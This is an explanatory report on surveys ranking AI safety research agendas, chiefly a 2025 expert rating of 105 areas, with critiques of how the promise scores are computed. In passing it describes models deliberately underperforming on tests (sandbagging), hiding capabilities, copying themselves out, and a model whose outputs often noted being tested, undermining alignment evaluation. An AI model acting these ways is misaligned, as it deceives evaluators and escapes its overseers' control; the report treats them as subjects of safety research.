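# Surveys of AI safety researchers' priorities: which research agendas they rank highest, and how the answers are weighted

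## What the surveys ask, and the kinds of research they compare

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of aims their developers never intended. The field is young and its members disagree about method. Some study the internal workings of models, while others build tests for dangerous abilities or try to prove theorems. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared aim and method. Since 2016, organisations have surveyed researchers about AI and its risks, and more recently about which agendas deserve the most effort.

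Much of the technical programme goes back to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, it set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well by a route its designers did not want), supervision at scale, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. They describe AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and present-day social harms, as a separate community with mostly separate authors. The surveys lean towards safety, but *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) includes fairness, privacy and ethics in its list of 105 research areas.

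### Five agendas

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, which people cannot discover from the outputs alone. Researchers in the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour. In one early project, researchers examined a text-processing network neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

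Control research aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend and may work against human oversight. The non-profit lab Redwood Research developed the idea for language models that only produce text. Researchers are now extending it to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate without help. One example is debate, proposed in 2018, in which models criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can more easily confirm a flaw that a rival model has pointed out than find it alone.

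Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, especially dangerous things such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers and more than 100 contributors, gives a less dangerous example, a benchmark of software tasks that take human professionals from seconds to hours. The score is the length of the longest tasks the model can do reliably.

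Theory work is mathematical or conceptual. It includes formal verification (proving that a system meets a stated safety property), decision theory, and embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2020 paper on embedded agency, for instance, discusses the problems that arise when an agent has to model itself and has no clear boundary with its surroundings.

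The boundaries between these kinds of research are rough. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, "control" covers monitoring any system after its creation and intervening where needed, even if nobody suspects the system of misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues have no top-level category called control. They list control of untrusted models as one sub-area and acknowledge that it overlaps with another, the monitoring of agents. But two of their twenty categories cover evaluations, and they separate the study of why deep learning works from safety theory. An agenda's rank therefore depends partly on how finely the survey's designers divided it.

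### Why people want a ranking, and why research results do not supply one

O'Brien and colleagues name three things that hold the field back: too little funding, too few people with the right skills, and uncertainty about which of the many possible research directions reduce the most risk for a given effort. They designed their survey to address that uncertainty. They argue that without guidance, funders and newcomers tend to follow the most visible labs and the prevailing style of research, which may crowd out better work that gets less publicity.

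In December 2026 Garg, a newcomer to the field, described months of mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety research positions in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Applying meant reading many project descriptions, and Garg eventually collected the projects of four fellowship programmes to see which research the field was backing for its next generation.

Research agendas can't be ranked from their results alone, mainly because they report those results in different units. An interpretability paper describes a mechanism, an evaluation gives a success rate, and a theory paper gives a proof. There is no common measure of harm prevented for comparing them, and the worst harms at issue have not happened, so nobody can count how many of them a paper averted.

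Even within one agenda, research results can be only weakly linked to safety. Barez and colleagues centre their review on whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss. Evaluations have a similar problem. The testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment (whether its behaviour and goals are the intended ones), because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

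Results sometimes settle a choice between tools. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into readable features, and gave that work a lower priority. This helps someone choose an interpretability method but gives little help in deciding between interpretability and control.

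Comparing whole research agendas requires guessing what the same people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Replying to Braun (2026) in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done more valuable work instead. Readers might discount his judgment somewhat, since Redwood developed control, which competes for the same researchers.

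Counting how many researchers work on each agenda does not avoid this problem. Braun complains that job and funding incentives discourage researchers from taking on ambitious problems. If so, the number of people working on an agenda reflects who is hiring as well as how valuable researchers think it is, whereas researchers answering a survey at least report their beliefs directly.

### Four questions in one

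"Which research matters most?" can mean at least four things:

- What matters most overall? This is importance: how much harm would be avoided if an area's problems were solved.
- What is most tractable? Tractability is how much progress a stated amount of extra money or effort would buy.
- Where should the next dollar or researcher go? This is the marginal question, and its answer depends on both importance and tractability.
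- What would the respondent choose to work on? Skills, taste and available jobs all come into this one.

Some surveys ask about a research area's importance separately from its tractability or cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues gave respondents two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems and their infrastructure, asked its experts for the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. Fourteen workshop participants scored the areas, and seven other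 experts assessed how hard each would be to carry out.

Neglectedness is how little effort an area receives relative to its value. It matters for the marginal question because the first people to enter an area usually find the easiest gains, so later arrivals achieve less for the same effort. But it is easy to count twice, because the tractability statement above is about *additional* money, and a respondent who thinks an area is crowded can already give it a lower rating there.

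The word "margin" can also be ambiguous. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which polled attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026, asked whether "on the current margin" the community should direct more or less resources to various risks and fields. One commenter suspected that some attendees imagined the whole budget growing, so that everything could have more, while others imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. One respondent thought all the issues deserved much more support, and so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected.

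The table uses the views of an invented researcher, Mara, to show how far the four answers can diverge. Importance is the harm that would be avoided if an agenda fully succeeded, on a scale where scalable oversight scores 100. Progress is the share of the agenda's problems that another $10 million would solve.

| Agenda | Importance | Progress from $10 million more | Importance × progress |
|---|---|---|---|
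| Scalable oversight | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Theory work | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| Control | 60 | 3% | 1.8 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Evaluations | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |

When asked what matters most overall, Mara says scalable oversight. She considers evaluations the most tractable because she knows how to build a good test and how long it takes. She would give the next $10 million to control because she thinks few teams have tried it and cheap experiments remain. She works on interpretability herself because she has six years of training in it and would be a mediocre control researcher.

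Her answers are consistent, but a funder who saw only her importance scores would fund scalable oversight and, by her estimates, get a little over half the benefit of funding control.

The arithmetic is cruder than real judgement because it assumes that solving 3% of a problem is worth 3% as much as solving all of it. That may suit evaluations, where each test is useful by itself, but it seems wrong for a proof that is worthless until complete. The arithmetic also treats money as the only thing in short supply. Researchers working on an agenda may be able to use much more computing power but have nobody free to supervise another junior researcher.

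### Answer formats

The form of the answer limits what a respondent can express, whichever question the survey asks.

A Likert scale is an ordered set of answers, usually five, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Respondents judge each item by itself, so the method works for long lists, and O'Brien and colleagues could let people skip unfamiliar areas or answer "I don't know". But respondents don't have to make trade-offs, and can strongly agree that everything is important. The scale also has a highest answer, so someone who thinks that one area would prevent a single industrial disaster and another would prevent human extinction may strongly agree with the importance statement for both, since both exceed its threshold of 100 deaths. Averaging the answers then treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

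The summit survey used a variant that ran from "much less" to "much more", scored from −2 to +2. Ratings showed how attendees wanted spending to change from its present level, so an attendee could consider an area vital and still answer "less" because it already had enough.

Limiting respondents to a few picks forces them to prioritize to some extent. The summit's attendees could also pick up to three of 14 sub-fields to receive significantly more resources. This kind of question takes seconds to answer, but the answers don't show how respondents would rank their picks or what they think of the other areas. An area that every respondent would have placed fourth gets no votes, just like an area that everyone considers useless.

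In a forced ranking, respondents put every item in order, with no ties. The ranking shows which item came fourth, but not how far apart the items are. Mara would put scalable oversight above theory work whether the gap between them was one point or fifty. Ranking also tires people quickly, and hardly anyone could put 105 areas into a meaningful order.

Dividing points comes closest to writing a budget. If Mara had 100 points to divide by importance, she would give 32, 26, 19, 13 and 10, in the order of the table. Her answer would show how far apart she places the agendas but not how highly she rates them overall. A respondent who thinks every agenda is vital and one who thinks they are all nearly hopeless can give the same division, and neither can say that the total should grow.

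A survey's sampling frame is the list or group from which its organisers draw respondents. O'Brien and colleagues drew mainly on authors whose papers they had cited as examples of each research area. The response rate is the share of people invited who answer. In their survey, 53 of 515 did, or about one in ten.

### Surveys since 2016

Few of the surveys below asked respondents to compare research agendas. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the earlier published surveys covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety. If it is unclear when a survey was conducted, the year given is its year of publication.

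- 2016: researchers with papers at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two leading meetings in machine learning.
- September to October 2019: 524 researchers, drawn from authors at the same two conferences.
- 2021: people working on long-term risks from AI, in *Existential risk from AI survey results*.
- 2022: authors of peer-reviewed papers at top AI venues.
- Autumn 2023: 2,778 authors from such venues, in a larger survey by the same team.
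- 2023: experts on the safety and governance of advanced AI, for the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- 2024: about 125 alignment researchers, whom the company AE Studio surveyed, as reported by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.
- 2024: 17 people working in AI safety, in loosely structured interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*.
- December 2024 to March 2025: the 53 specialists of O'Brien and colleagues.
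- 2025: 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.
- 2025: about a tenth of 1,090 invited professionals in AI, machine learning and AI safety.
- April 2025 and May 2026: participants in two international meetings in Singapore, more than 100 of them at the second, who commented on drafts of the Singapore Consensus.
- February 2026: 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security.
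- July 2026: more than 20 experts, for *AI Security Priorities*.
- July 2026: a panel of 14 alignment researchers, alongside an open online vote, for Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*.

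## Specialists' ratings of 105 research areas

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed attempt so far to rank safety research agendas. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas. The specialists gave some of the highest scores to evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of AI agents, and the lowest to the mathematical theory of deep learning. Interpretability areas were spread throughout the ranking. The scores have two decimal places, but most areas had fewer than ten raters, and the top-ranked area had three for one question and four for the other.

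### Building the list

The list began with a 2024 review of unsolved problems in language-model safety by Usman Anwar and colleagues. About 15 specialists then suggested additions, cuts and changes in October and November 2024, and a small group tested the survey in December. The final version had 20 categories of three to seven areas each.

To be included, an area had to be technical and concern the model itself or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on or the tools that monitor it. This ruled out policy and governance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own judgement in choosing the areas, and respondents later named 16 research directions missing from the list. The list also covers some topics in more detail than others, with one area for control, a category of seven for interpretability, and 13 areas across two security categories.

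### Invitations and answers

On 21 December 2024 the team contacted 470 researchers, including people who had written the papers cited in the list and others found through further reading and recommendations. In February it contacted 45 more people to fill categories that had few answers. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area (10.3%, although the published report gives 10.6%).

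Of the 43 who described themselves, about half were academics and one worked mainly for a government. About 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field, and 7% gave public policy.

Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them. They made 546 assessments across the 105 areas, an average of 5.2 per area and about ten per respondent. The report gives the 5.2 figure in a sentence about respondents, but it is the average per area.

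Respondents chose which categories to rate, so different people rated different parts of the list. If the few people who rated multi-agent research were generous raters or favored their own field, all the multi-agent areas would get higher ratings. Comparisons within a category are more reliable because mostly the same people rated everything in it.

### The two questions

Respondents rated how much they agreed with the importance and tractability statements given earlier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Severe harm meant "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". Tractability meant that spending about $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

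The importance and tractability statements don't quite match. The first is about solving an area's core problems and using the solutions, while the second is about measurable progress, which might be only a small step toward a solution. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that a two-year, $10 million test puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage.

Each area's promise score is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, with a maximum of 25. Other ways of combining the answers would change the order, as the next section explains. An area would score 9 if its average answer to both statements was "neutral" and 16 if it was "agree". Of the 76 areas with enough ratings for a score, 19 reached 16 or more and only nine fell below 9, so respondents thought fairly well of most of what they rated. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or a 5 on both statements.

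### Scores by agenda

The table covers the agendas this report follows. Where the two questions had different numbers of raters, the number for importance comes first.

| Agenda | Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluations | Deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
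| Evaluations | Cyber capabilities | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Evaluations | Latent or previously unmeasured capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Evaluations | Methodology and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14/15 |
| Evaluations | Simplified models built to study misalignment | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| Evaluations | Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 24 | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15.50 | 15/16 |
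| Evaluations | Making evaluations more robust | 25 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 15.45 | 15 |
| Monitoring and control | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Monitoring and control | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8/7 |
| Interpretability | Transparency | 29 | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 8 |
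| Interpretability | Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Interpretability | Explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 8/7 |
| Interpretability | Foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 8/7 |
| Interpretability | Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7/6 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
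| Scalable oversight | Better ways to elicit human preferences | 43 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 10/9 |
| Scalable oversight | Iterated distillation and amplification | 47 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
| Scalable oversight | Recursive reward modelling | 63 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 9/8 |
| Scalable oversight | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| Safety theory | Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
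| Safety theory | Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| Safety theory | Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| Safety theory | Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Safety theory | Causal incentives | 71 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 10 |
| Safety theory | Control theory | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 11/10 |
| Deep learning theory | Theoretical foundations | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 3 |
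| Deep learning theory | Double descent and overparameterisation | 74 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Deep learning theory | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 75 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| Deep learning theory | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow, an area outside these agendas, ranked first with a score of 21.25. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. One respondent worried that better forecasts would also help developers build more capable systems, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

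O'Brien and colleagues call their 15 top-ranked areas the most promising and say that each averaged at least 4 on both questions. But two of them averaged less than 4 for tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanistic understanding of how language models reason (3.50). Under the stated rule, transparency and communication between AI agents (ranked 16th) and pluralistic value alignment (ranked 19th) should have taken their places. Pluralistic value alignment aims to make systems work for people with different values.

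**Evaluations and monitoring.** The three evaluations of specific dangers scored very high, but only three or four respondents rated each one. One more respondent answering "neutral" to both questions would have moved chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations from second place to joint 14th.

The result for latent capabilities is much firmer. Researchers in this area look for harmful abilities that ordinary tests miss, including those a model hides by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. Sixteen people rated the area, more than rated any other. The published means and variances are enough to reconstruct their answers. Fifteen agreed or strongly agreed that the area was important and one was neutral, and all 16 agreed or strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress. One concern in the comments was that researchers might find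 the abilities they suspected but miss the ones nobody had thought of.

Nine specialists rated agent monitoring. Respondents favoured more funding for it, but wanted to prioritise monitoring systems outside direct government control because the same tools could be used for surveillance.

Multi-agent research also did well. Its six areas ranked between 7th and 18th, with four to seven raters per question. All five areas in the category for the science of evaluation were in the top 25, although O'Brien and colleagues write that only evaluations of specific dangers matched multi-agent research in having every area in the top 30. One of the four areas in the specific dangers category had no score.

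Only four specialists rated control, so its 15th place is weak evidence of how it compares with agent monitoring or debate. It did score well above the other four areas in its category, robustness, which also had four raters each. Among those, defences against poisoned training data scored 14.06 and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) scored 12.19.

Two areas of interpretability research ranked far apart. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a network that represent a concept or carry out a task, came 60th. Differences between groups of raters can't explain much of this gap, because the two areas are in the same category and had six to eight raters each. The specialists apparently thought the next $10 million would be better spent checking whether interpretability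 methods work than producing more analyses with them.

Two more areas that many people would call interpretability were in other categories. The study of how language models reason ranked 12th, and changes to training that make models easier to interpret ranked 27th, with a score of 15.20 from five raters. The rank of "interpretability" could therefore be anywhere from 12th to 60th, depending on which projects the term includes.

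Respondents thought the two best-known proposals for **scalable oversight** were important, but were less sure that $10 million would produce much progress. Debate averaged 4.10 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, while iterated distillation and amplification averaged 4.00 and 3.22. In the second method, AI assistants help break a hard task into parts that people can check, researchers train a stronger model on the results, and the process repeats.

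Even so, O'Brien and colleagues include "scalable oversight tools" in what funders should support immediately, citing high promise and strong consensus. The highest-ranked area in their scalable oversight category is debate, at 32nd. They may have meant tools for monitoring agents, which did score highly.

**Theory.** Safety theory had 10 to 12 raters per area, so its low ranking is better supported than the very high scores for some evaluations. Deep learning theory ranked even lower, but with only three raters per area. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred practical work to theory. That seems broadly right given how they defined tractability. However, the theory of evaluation scored 15.50 with up to 16 raters, ahead of debate and all but one area in the interpretability category.

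### Important but hard

Some areas scored much higher for importance than for tractability. The table lists nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance and had the widest gaps, but the report's summary gives the number as eight.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7/6 |
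| Mechanistic understanding of model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3/4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

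Six of the nine are about security. Access control, for example, limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and through which interfaces. Confidential computing protects weights and data inside secure hardware while the model is running.

The summary overstates the difficulty when it describes the hard areas as "not tractable" at this scale. Only access control and self-copying scored below the neutral point of 3, and the study of model reasoning, at 3.50, is also on the list of most promising areas. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security. Respondents didn't rate how much $100 million or five years would achieve, so the survey can't confirm that this is good advice, though it may well be.

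### Agreement and disagreement

To measure agreement, the team averaged the variance of the importance ratings and the variance of the tractability ratings. A low figure means that the raters gave similar answers. The five areas it lists as having the strongest agreement are:

- latent or unmeasured capabilities (0.29)
- multi-agent security (0.34)
- validating and applying interpretability methods (0.44)
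- evaluation methodology and metrics (0.45)
- oversight and monitoring of agents (0.47)

All five are among the first 15 areas, though the report's text gives the number as four. The text also describes evaluation methodology as having the second-lowest variance, apparently because it is second in the published table, but that table runs from the weakest agreement to the strongest.

Respondents disagreed most about verifiable and robust AI architectures (combined variance 2.80), the attempt to build systems simple and transparent enough for people to prove that they are safe. The mean tractability rating was 3.33, and only one set of answers fits the published figures. Five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. A funder who saw only the mean could mistake this sharp split over whether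 the approach can work at all for mild interest.

Feature and circuit analysis came next, at 2.56. Its mean importance rating of 3.43 again reflects disagreement rather than indifference, because none of the seven raters can have answered "neutral". Either four or five agreed that the area was important, and the others disagreed. Although the area ranked low, it would be wrong to tell a funder that specialists dismissed it.

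Four of the ten most divisive areas are in hardware and infrastructure security, including data-centre security at 2.21. Raters may have disagreed about the threat as well as the remedies, since their importance ratings also had high variance.

### The areas without scores

The ranking omits 29 of the 105 areas because two or fewer people answered one of the questions about them. They include every area in five categories:

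- fairness (six areas)
- ethics (five)
- privacy (five)
- accountability (four)
- safety in systems other than language models, such as robots (four)

The other five are four areas concerning how models learn, reason and scale, and evaluations of whether AI can do AI research.

Areas are missing from the ranking because too few people rated them, whatever scores they received. Privacy modelling would be absent even if two people had given it the top mark for both importance and tractability. The 76 ranked areas account for about 505 of the 546 assessments, which leaves an average of one or two for each of the others. The survey therefore offers no evidence that specialists prefer evaluations to fairness research. The top-ranked area only just qualified, and another area would have come first if one of the three people who rated its importance had skipped the question.

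O'Brien and colleagues say they spread invitations roughly evenly across the categories, so the invitations did not cause the imbalance. They suggest that the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have skewed the answers towards topics popular in that field. The definition of severe harm on the survey's opening page could also have contributed. Someone who studies biased hiring software, for example, may have read it and decided that the survey was meant for other people.

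AI research evaluations, which test whether a model can come up with research ideas, improve algorithms or advance AI by itself, unfortunately received no score. The other three areas in the same category came second, third and fifth with three or four raters each, so one or two more answers might have given this one a score. Concern about the subject continues. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

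### Changes since the answers

The answers are now about two years old. O'Brien and colleagues noted in their report that reasoning models had already raised new problems. These models work through a question at length before answering, so developers can improve results by giving them more computing time as well as by training larger models. This complicates the top-ranked area, where researchers had mostly tried to predict a model's abilities from its size and training.

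AI agents have also become more common. According to *AI Security Priorities*, by early 2026 organisations were using AI in software development, infrastructure management and autonomous operations, often without established methods for assessing the security risks. Respondents who rated agent monitoring in early 2025 were partly judging a future need. Now that the need is current, a new group would probably rate its importance at least as highly. Their tractability rating is harder to guess, because further work could have used up the easiest gains or made the next ones easier to find.

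Opinion within interpretability has moved toward the ratings. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for the feature analysis that respondents had ranked 60th. In the May 2026 discussion that Braun started, Buck Shlegeris wished that interpretability researchers had taken a more pragmatic approach earlier or been much more careful in describing their progress toward ambitious goals. By November, Barez and colleagues were calling evaluation methodology and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems in interpretability, which closely matches respondents' preference for validating methods.

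Apollo Research had trouble evaluating Claude 4.6 because the model so often mentioned being tested. This makes research on hidden capabilities look more important, but it casts some doubt on the specialists' unanimous view that $10 million would bring significant progress.

### Is there a newer survey?

O'Brien and colleagues presented the same data at ICML 2025, with "safety" in place of "reliability" in the title. They had hoped to create a continuously updated version, but no second edition seems to have appeared.

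Other surveys from 2026 cover different topics. Brazilek and colleagues polled their panel on controversies in alignment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of different risks, but not how feasible or effective remedies would be. Its results could help someone decide which risks matter most, but wouldn't be enough to decide which research to fund.

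*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, comes closest. Its workshop participants all scored the importance of projects from the same list of 68, so its comparisons between projects are less affected by different people rating different areas. But its scope is much narrower. Most of the projects concern protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage or misuse, and it has nothing comparable to the 2025 ratings of debate or embedded agency.

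Where the two lists overlap, security work again looks important but hard. Confidential computing came fourth for importance in 2026, with 42.73 on a scale from −10 to 100, but its cost-effectiveness score of 0.02 was the lowest of the 20 projects with published figures. An online hub of security guidance had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, though it scored only 8.75 for importance. The cost-effectiveness formula also lowers a project's score when other groups are already working on it, so confidential computing's low score reflects existing effort as well as difficulty. The 2025 respondents, who were not asked separately about existing effort, rated confidential computing's tractability at 3.43, slightly better than neutral.

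## How ratings are turned into a ranking

The ranking by O'Brien and colleagues depends partly on how they combined the answers. Other reasonable methods would have put a different area first.

### The promise score

The formula is:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

Emergence and scaling patterns ranked first with a score of 21.25, the product of 5.00 for importance (three raters) and 4.25 for tractability (four raters).

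The promise score is the product of the average answers to the two questions, which can differ a lot from the average of each person's own product. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 on both questions and another gives it 1 on both. Both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9, but the raters' own products are 25 and 1, which average 13. An area that both raters answered "neutral" about on both questions would also score 9. The published method has the advantage of working when different numbers of people answer the two questions, as happened with emergence.

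O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two ratings because they thought an area should do well on both questions to deserve priority. Multiplying also made sense for Mara, the invented researcher, because she had estimated amounts of harm and shares of a problem solved.

The respondents only said how strongly they agreed with two statements. Such answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them.

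Engineers and hospitals have argued about this for years because failure mode and effects analysis, a common safety method, multiplies ratings of how severe, likely and detectable a failure is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who rates a patient's improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good. A risk assessment for particle therapy, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), extends the objection to averaging ratings across raters, as the promise score does. It adds that many combinations of ratings give the same product, so a larger product does not necessarily mean a greater risk.

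*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) suggests replacing the numbers with the words they stand for, which shows that there is no clear way to multiply "high risk" by "low severity".

An area rated 5 and 4 is still very probably a better bet than one rated 2 and 2, so the calculation seems acceptable as a rough guide, although purists would forbid it. But small differences between scores are not very reliable, and neither are places in the ranking that depend on how the answers were coded.

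### Multiplying, adding and cut-offs

Specialists thought access control was important (average rating 4.75) but hard (2.75 for tractability), so its rank can depend heavily on the rule used to combine the two ratings. The table applies several rules to these averages.

| Rule | Access control's score | Place among 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, answers coded 0 to 4 | 6.56 | 48th |
| Multiply, answers coded 1 to 5 (as published) | 13.06 | 44th |
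| Add | 7.50 | joint 36th |
| Add, with importance counted twice | 12.25 | joint 18th |
| Importance alone | 4.75 | joint 3rd |
| Require at least 4 on both | fails on tractability | excluded |

Multiplying the two ratings lowers the score of any area whose ratings are uneven, because the product of two numbers equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. Defences against poisoned training data scored 3.75 on both questions, which gives a sum of 7.50 and a product of 14.06. Access control has the same sum, but its ratings are two points apart, so its product is one point lower.

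Whether to multiply or add the ratings depends on what they mean. If each step up the scale stood for a fixed amount, multiplying would be about right. If each step stood for a fixed multiple, such as three times as much harm prevented, the ratings would behave like logarithms, and adding them would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Nobody asked the respondents which meaning they intended, and most probably had neither in mind.

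The first row of the table shows that coding "strongly disagree" as 0 instead of 1 moves access control down four places, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them avoids this, because the new coding lowers every area's sum by the same two points. With a zero on the scale, multiplying can also let one question override the other. If every rater strongly disagreed that an area was tractable, its score would be zero however important they thought it was.

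A government planning a ten-year programme could reasonably rank agendas by importance alone, because the tractability question covered only $10 million of spending over two years. A small foundation that did the same might spend its whole budget on access control and see little progress.

Cut-offs are easy to explain and stop a very high rating on one question from making up for a low one on the other. But they treat near misses as failures. Six people rated the tractability of multi-agent security, with a mean of exactly 4. If one of them had answered one point lower, the area would have missed the cut-off, which requires at least 4 on both questions, despite having the eighth-highest promise score.

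Health researchers have more experience with this kind of scoring. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, experts score proposed studies on several criteria, usually five, such as whether a study can answer its question and how much disease the result could prevent. The organisers then average the scores across the criteria. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* weighted the criteria using a poll of other people with a stake in the results. A parent whose child had died of pneumonia might care most about reducing deaths, for instance, while a health planner might care most about whether a treatment could reach patients. The steering committee for *Prioritizing research for integrated implementation of early childhood development* considered such weights but decided to count all five criteria equally.

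Averaging five criteria lets a strong answer on one offset a weak answer on another. This works when every criterion is desirable but none is essential, which is less true of AI safety research. An area where no progress is possible is worth nothing to a funder, however important it is, but averaging would still give it half marks. Some form of multiplication is probably the right approach, but it needs better inputs than levels of agreement. A survey could ask what share of a problem $10 million would solve and multiply those answers instead.

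### Correcting for small samples

Of the eight areas with only three importance ratings each, three ranked in the top 12 and five in the bottom nine. Chance would tend to produce this pattern. Three people are far more likely than sixteen to all answer 5, so areas with few raters tend to collect at both ends of a ranking.

A common remedy is to pull each average towards the overall average, and to pull harder when there are fewer raters:

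adjusted mean = (n × mean + k × overall mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters, and k sets how strongly the formula pulls a score toward the overall average. The effect is the same as adding k imaginary raters who all give that average. The 76 published means average 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability.

With k = 4, the adjusted importance of emergence is (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 3.82) / 7 = 4.33. Its adjusted tractability is (4 × 4.25 + 4 × 3.53) / 8 = 3.89. Multiplying the two gives a new score of 16.8.

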